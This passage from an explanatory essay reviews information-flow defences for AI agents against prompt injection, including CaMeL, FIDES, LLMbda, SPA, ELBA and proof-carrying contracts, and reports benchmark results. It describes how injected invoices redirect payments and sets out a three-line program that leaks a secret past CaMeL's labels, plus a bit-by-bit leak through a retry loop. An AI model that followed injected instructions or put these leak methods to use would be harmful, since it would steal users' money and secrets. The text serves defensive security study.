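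Even the persuasion study somewhat supports limiting an AI's reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a very persuasive AI may not be able to contact the people it is meant to persuade, because messaging systems and online platforms control access.

That barrier is low for an assistant that people open by choice, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. An operator could run every conversation in its own partition and prove that no conversation affects any other. If the second assistant ran in every partition, every arthritis patient who asked about methotrexate would get the same fatal answer, even though no forbidden flow occurred between partitions.

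## Information-flow control on AI agents: what it stops and what it costs

On both views, isolation closes some routes to harm and leaves others open. The disagreement is about how much harm passes through the channels that must stay open for an AI system to be useful, and whether engineers can narrow those channels without making the system useless. No proof can settle either question, but since 2025 several groups have built flow policies into AI agents and counted how many tasks the agents still complete and how many attacks still succeed.

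### Prompt injection

An agent that handles email or invoices reads text that strangers wrote. The language model receives this text in the same input as the user's instructions and may treat part of it as an instruction, as in Bhattarai and Vu's example of a document with hidden text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, along with an instruction to the agent. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay. The hidden instruction may change what the agent does, but even an agent that ignores it and takes the right steps will pay the attacker, because the account number is wrong.

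Both are failures of integrity in Biba's sense, because untrusted data determines a trusted action. The attacker never touches the bank account and the agent does the damage, so they are closer to Biba's example of poisoned food than to his example of a knife. A secret may leak afterwards if the instruction tells the agent to send one, but a policy that protects only secrets would not stop the payment, which need not involve any.

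Developers can scan incoming text for suspicious instructions, or train the model to ignore them. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, consider scanning an arms race, because attackers respond to each new detector by finding a way round it. Training can fail too. According to Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, an automated attacker that OpenAI built consistently got past the defences of the company's own GPT-5.5. Information-flow control tracks where a text came from, regardless of its content.

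### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, in 2025. Suppose a user asks it to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model, which sees the user's request but no web pages, writes a short program that fetches the page, finds the account number and sends the money.
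2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with the people who may receive it.
3. When the program needs something from the page, a "quarantined" model reads the page and returns the account number. This model cannot use any tools.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. The policy for payments might require an account number from a trusted source. This number came from a website, so the interpreter blocks the payment.

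CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but they describe data, whereas a capability in seL4 grants access to an object.

An instruction hidden on the page cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before anything reads the page. This protection doesn't need labels. Labels let the policy block a payment to a false account number, but the policy also blocks the payment when nobody has tampered with the website.

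FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues also published in 2025, lets the planning model look at results and then decide what to do next:

1. FIDES keeps two labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity, on everything the planning model has read so far.
2. When the model reads something new, FIDES updates both labels. The whole context becomes as secret as the most secret item in it and only as trusted as the least trusted.
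3. Before each tool call, FIDES checks these labels and those of the data in the call, and blocks the call if it violates the tool's policy.
4. A quarantined model can read untrusted data in the planning model's place, which keeps the planning model's own labels clean.

The second step is Biba's low-water mark policy with a secrecy label added.

### Secrets that slip past the labels

Garby and colleagues showed that a program can leak a secret on CaMeL despite the labels. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. A program that simply emails the attacker when the balance is high will fail, because the interpreter notices that the decision to send depends on secret data. The leak needs two more variables, tmp and rich, which both start out true and public:

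> if the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false
>
> if tmp is true, set rich to false
>
> if rich is true, send the email

| | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tmp after the first line | false, secret | true, public |
| Second line | does not run | sets rich to false |
| rich after the second line | true, public | false, public |
| Third line | sends the email | sends nothing |

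CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a step that depends on a secret changes it. When the balance is high, the step that would change the variable `rich` never runs, so `rich` stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. As with other violations of noninterference, the leak can be seen only by comparing this run with one where the balance is low.

CaMeL can also leak data because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that has no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can make the loop repeat can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

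By design, FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover secrets leaked through a program's decisions. FIDES also has an option, turned off in its designers' own tests, to let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no. Its proven noninterference theorem covers only one fixed form of agent. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its paper describes formalisation as important future work.

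### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers any agent a programmer might write, so they designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language with commands for prompting a model and for copying or clearing its conversation. A programmer can use these commands to recreate CaMeL's two models by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, having the model read the untrusted page there, and returning to the original.

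Every value in the language can carry the labels "untrusted" and "secret", and anything a program computes from a value inherits that value's labels. Steps that run only if a condition holds also inherit the condition's labels. The conversation carries the labels of everything that has entered it, and code the model writes runs with the conversation's labels. The theorem therefore holds for any code a hijacked model might write, much as seL4's theorems hold for any program in a partition.

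Like von Oheimb's nonleakage, the theorem compares two starting points that differ only in data the observer cannot see. Rushby's equation requires the observer's outputs to be equal, which is too strict here because a language model samples its words at random and can give different answers from the same starting point. The theorem therefore has to compare the probabilities of outcomes.

It also can't cover what someone learns from whether a program finishes. Suppose a program sends a public message to the model and then, only if a secret is true, a second message. The conversation would become secret if the second message were sent and stay public otherwise, which is how the email program leaked the balance. The LLMbda interpreter prevents this by stopping the program at the second message. But then the program stops only if the secret is true, so anyone who can see whether it stopped learns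 the secret. Most information-flow guarantees permit this kind of leak.

Let μ(x) be the probability that a program ends in outcome x, as the observer sees it, from one starting point, and let ν(x) be the same probability from the other. Programs that stop early or run forever have no outcome, so each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(x) such that

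> μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every outcome x, and the ω(x) add up to at most 1

Suppose a program answers "yes" or "no" with probability ½ each from one starting point, and from the other answers "yes" with probability ½ and otherwise gets stuck. Taking ω = μ satisfies the conditions, because the program could have behaved identically from both if it had not got stuck. If it always answered "yes" from one starting point and always "no" from the other, ω would have to give both answers probability 1. These probabilities add up to 2, so the program would violate the theorem's condition.

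Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, which was a mistake. In the example, the finished runs output "yes" half the time from one starting point and every time from the other, so this definition would reject two cases that differ only in whether the program gets stuck.

They also proved that the leak, measured as half the sum of the differences between μ(x) and ν(x), is at most the average probability that the program doesn't finish. In the example, both equal ¼. If the program always finishes, the limit is zero, so the probabilities must be identical.

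The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that replaces every computation involving hidden data with a fixed dummy value. Its outcomes cannot depend on the hidden data, and it finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities supply ω for both starting points. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean, and the theorems directly cover the interpreter that calls the language model, which is also written in Lean. The proof assumes that each of the model's replies follows a fixed probability distribution given the conversation. It also covers only tools and data sources that the programmer has modelled inside the language, a limitation Garby and colleagues acknowledge.

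### How much the checks add, and what they cost

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. Attackers hide instructions in the data the agent's tools return, and the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2 and the policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs, compared with 32 with the checks off. It resisted every attack in the runs it completed. Garby and colleagues describe FIDES's own results on AgentDojo as strong, although its designers set aside two injections as outside the scope of their policies.

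With the checks off, CaMeL also resisted all but five of 622 attacks across two models. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so writing the plan first is generally enough to defeat it. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about how much security the labels add.

Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty with ELBA, a system in which agents write Haskell programs. A compiler rejects programs that could perform forbidden operations, and an existing flow-control library tracks labels while the programs run. All four models they tested resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks even with these checks off. They therefore changed the software so that a model that met an attack received only the attacker's instructions and followed them. The HACMS Red Team's root access to the Linux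 partition served the same purpose. Up to 42 per cent of these forced attacks succeeded with the checks off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them on. This is the best evidence in these studies that flow control stops attacks that have already taken over a model.

Girrens and Wang tested agents that keep information between requests, as in the invoice example. In their system, SPA, a model writes a complete plan for each request, and a checker follows the labels through the plan before any tool runs. SPA stores each result with its labels. On a later request, the planning model sees only a description of the stored item, and SPA retrieves the contents and labels only when the plan runs. For the test, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into two to five successive requests. When the stored item existed, later plans retrieved it 95.4 per cent of the time with the checks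 off and 89.9 per cent with them on.

| Test | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Attacks that succeeded, checks off | Attacks that succeeded, checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| SPA, single requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA, successive requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
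| ELBA, messaging under forced attack, GPT-5.4 | 558 of 735 | 338 of 735 | 114 of 735 | 0 of 735 |

With the checks on, the agent in each test failed about 40 to 45 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The figures are rough because the CaMeL test had only 16 different tasks and Girrens and Wang used one small model, but the reason for the failures should apply more widely. About 53 per cent of SPA's single-request runs stopped because the plan violated the flow policy, typically by passing the output of an untrusted tool to one that requires trusted data, as happens when an agent pays an honest invoice.

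Girrens and Wang also caution that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of delayed injection. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6 per cent of runs even when they showed the planning model the full contents of stored items without flow checks.

### Label creep

Labels accumulate as an agent works, which is called label creep. If an agent reads one secret document and keeps it in memory, everything it does afterwards counts as secret, and any agent that receives its results gets the label too. Biba's criticism of the low-water mark was an early complaint about this problem. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it.

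The researchers simulated groups of agents without using a language model. Each task consisted of 20 tool calls spread across five agents, and some calls needed the results of others. Some calls also returned sensitive data, and an agent that received such data, from a tool or from another agent, became sensitive and stayed so for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the loss as the share of calls that either returned sensitive data or ran in an agent that was already sensitive. They ran 1,000 tasks on ten arrangements, with up to 10,000 orderings of each task.

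In the ideal arrangement, agents communicated directly if and only if one needed the other's results. When four of the 20 calls returned sensitive data, the loss was higher than the ideal by about five percentage points if all messages passed through a central agent, four if they passed up and down a hierarchy and three if the agents formed a ring. Messages contaminate the agents they pass through. Across the nine fixed arrangements, the loss fell almost consistently as the share of possible links that were present rose (a rank correlation of −0.96).

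Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has its own memory, but someone has to monitor the links between them. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, much as the HACMS engineers put the camera software in its own partition.

Even the ideal arrangement lost calls, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design cannot replace declassification. The simulation probably overstates the practical loss, because it counts every sensitive call as lost, whereas a real policy would permit some. But it does show that, with a single sensitive call, the loss from a poor arrangement increased as tasks became longer.

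### Exceptions to the policy

Declassification and endorsement recover some of the lost tasks by permitting flows that the policy would otherwise block. LLMbda has an explicit endorsement command. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent replies to an untrusted email with the email's category as the subject. The model picks the category from a short list, and the program then endorses that category. An attacker can influence the choice, but can convey at most log₂ n bits with a list of n categories, or two bits for a list of four.

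Garby and colleagues also built a banking agent, Randori, whose planning model can write endorsements into its program before the agent reads any untrusted data. Randori first tests the program on invented data, so that errors from real data never reach the planning model. With GPT-5.2 and the flow checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off. Without endorsement, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one of the other models and from 31 to 26 with another.

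Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file because of the user's request. A flow policy could block this attack only by refusing all payment instructions from files, including honest ones. CaMeL's tests included the same case, which its threat model excludes.

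A general flow policy can state that untrusted data must not reach the payment tool. To decide which untrusted data is acceptable, someone has to know the application's requirements, such as what an invoice is, whom the user owes money and which files the user relies on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists release rules, the accuracy of labels and who has authority to grant exceptions among the things flow control depends on.

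Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot leak secrets, however often a program does it. They proved nothing comparable about the harm that endorsed data can do, and the number of bits endorsed does not limit that harm. If a hospital assistant endorses a choice between "once a week" and "once a day" for methotrexate, an attacker controls only one bit, but the wrong choice can kill the patient.

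The program that decides whether to release data may also make mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider an agent about to send an outside service text based on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates a 45 per cent chance that one message contains company secrets and a 25 per cent chance that the other does. A rule that blocks any message above 50 per cent lets both through. Yet the chance that at least one contains a secret is about 59 per cent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 per cent. The paper's method calculates an upper limit on the total risk without assuming independence and blocks the action if the limit is too high. It does assume that attackers cannot make the classifier fail more often, which is doubtful when an attacker writes the text being classified.

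### A proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, combine isolation with specifications that people write for a particular task. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can interact with the outside world only through the tools that a contract lists. To call a tool, it must supply a machine-checkable proof that the call will not break the contract.

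In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate and permits bookings only at hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating, so there is no proof that the booking meets the contract. An email then asks the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that call too, without having to recognise the email as prompt injection.

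To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, a call with input i in state s could lead to state s′. Let v be what the agent can see. The agent has to prove that

> for every state s that looks like v and satisfies C: there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C

States during the call count as well as the final state. After a €900 booking, for example, the agent could not prove that a €1,200 booking respects the budget. At least one s′ must exist, which prevents the fault that *Containment Verification* found in its own method, where a proof succeeds because its condition never applies.

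Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, that its own routine maintenance respects the contract, and that the models of the tools include everything the tools could do. The last assumption is the weakest in practice, because hotels, banks and consulates do not publish complete descriptions of their behaviour. The paper's listed contributions include theorems, a design and a Lean implementation, but no measurements of how many tasks agents complete under a contract.

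The guarantee is stronger than a flow policy because the clauses can refer to money, passports and hotels, but it covers only what the parties wrote. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract cannot correct mistakes in its terms. For judgements that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties choose an expert, perhaps a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its answer as true. The expert in the example rates hotels from photos and reviews, so someone who plants false reviews might still get the family booked into a bad hotel even though every proof is valid.

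### From the camera partition to the web page

The HACMS helicopter was arranged like these agents. Its Linux partition was untrusted, as a web page is to CaMeL, and could send data to a mission manager, which validated the data before acting on it. The kernel ensured that camera data could not bypass the mission manager, but engineers had to decide what it should accept.

Validation was easier on the helicopter because its components exchanged messages in fixed formats, whereas an agent reads ordinary language. CaMeL's quarantined model can extract an account number from a web page, which gives the data a fixed format, but an attacker's account number has the same format. The false coordinates in the HACMS flight demonstration were also correctly formatted. The geofence contained that attack without detecting that the coordinates were false, and a spending limit in a contract similarly caps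 the loss from a false invoice.

### Which harms a flow policy can express

| Harm | Example | Can a flow policy rule it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | An agent emails a customer's balance to a stranger | Yes, by keeping secret data from unapproved recipients |
| Hijacked action | Text on a web page makes an agent send money | Yes, by preventing untrusted text from deciding which tools run |
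| False value in a legitimate action | An invoice contains the attacker's account number | Yes, but the same rule blocks honest invoices unless someone endorses them |
| Malicious instructions in a file the user chose to follow | An attacker replaces the contents of a payment file | Only by refusing all such files |
| Bad advice | An assistant tells a patient to take methotrexate every day | No |
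| Harmful request from the authorised user | A station with full authority orders the helicopter into a building | No |

AgentDojo does not test the last two rows, because its attackers can act only through the data that tools return. Its low attack rates are therefore evidence that engineers can narrow some channels, but they do not measure how much harm passes through the channels that remain.

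A flow policy cannot rule out bad advice, because a label records where data came from, not whether it is correct. SPA will withhold untrusted text from the user if its policy requires that, which could stop a web page from planting false advice. But SPA labels a summary according to its source documents, so if the model misreads a trusted medical record, the mistaken summary is labelled as trusted.

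Harmful requests from the user are even harder to stop. Girrens and Wang's threat model treats the user's request as trusted, and CaMeL takes its plan from the request alone. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for a malicious user, since their monitor checks each tool call regardless of who caused it, but the monitor can stop a harmful action only if someone has already written a rule against it. Without such a rule, a system that protects the user's instructions from interference protects harmful instructions too.
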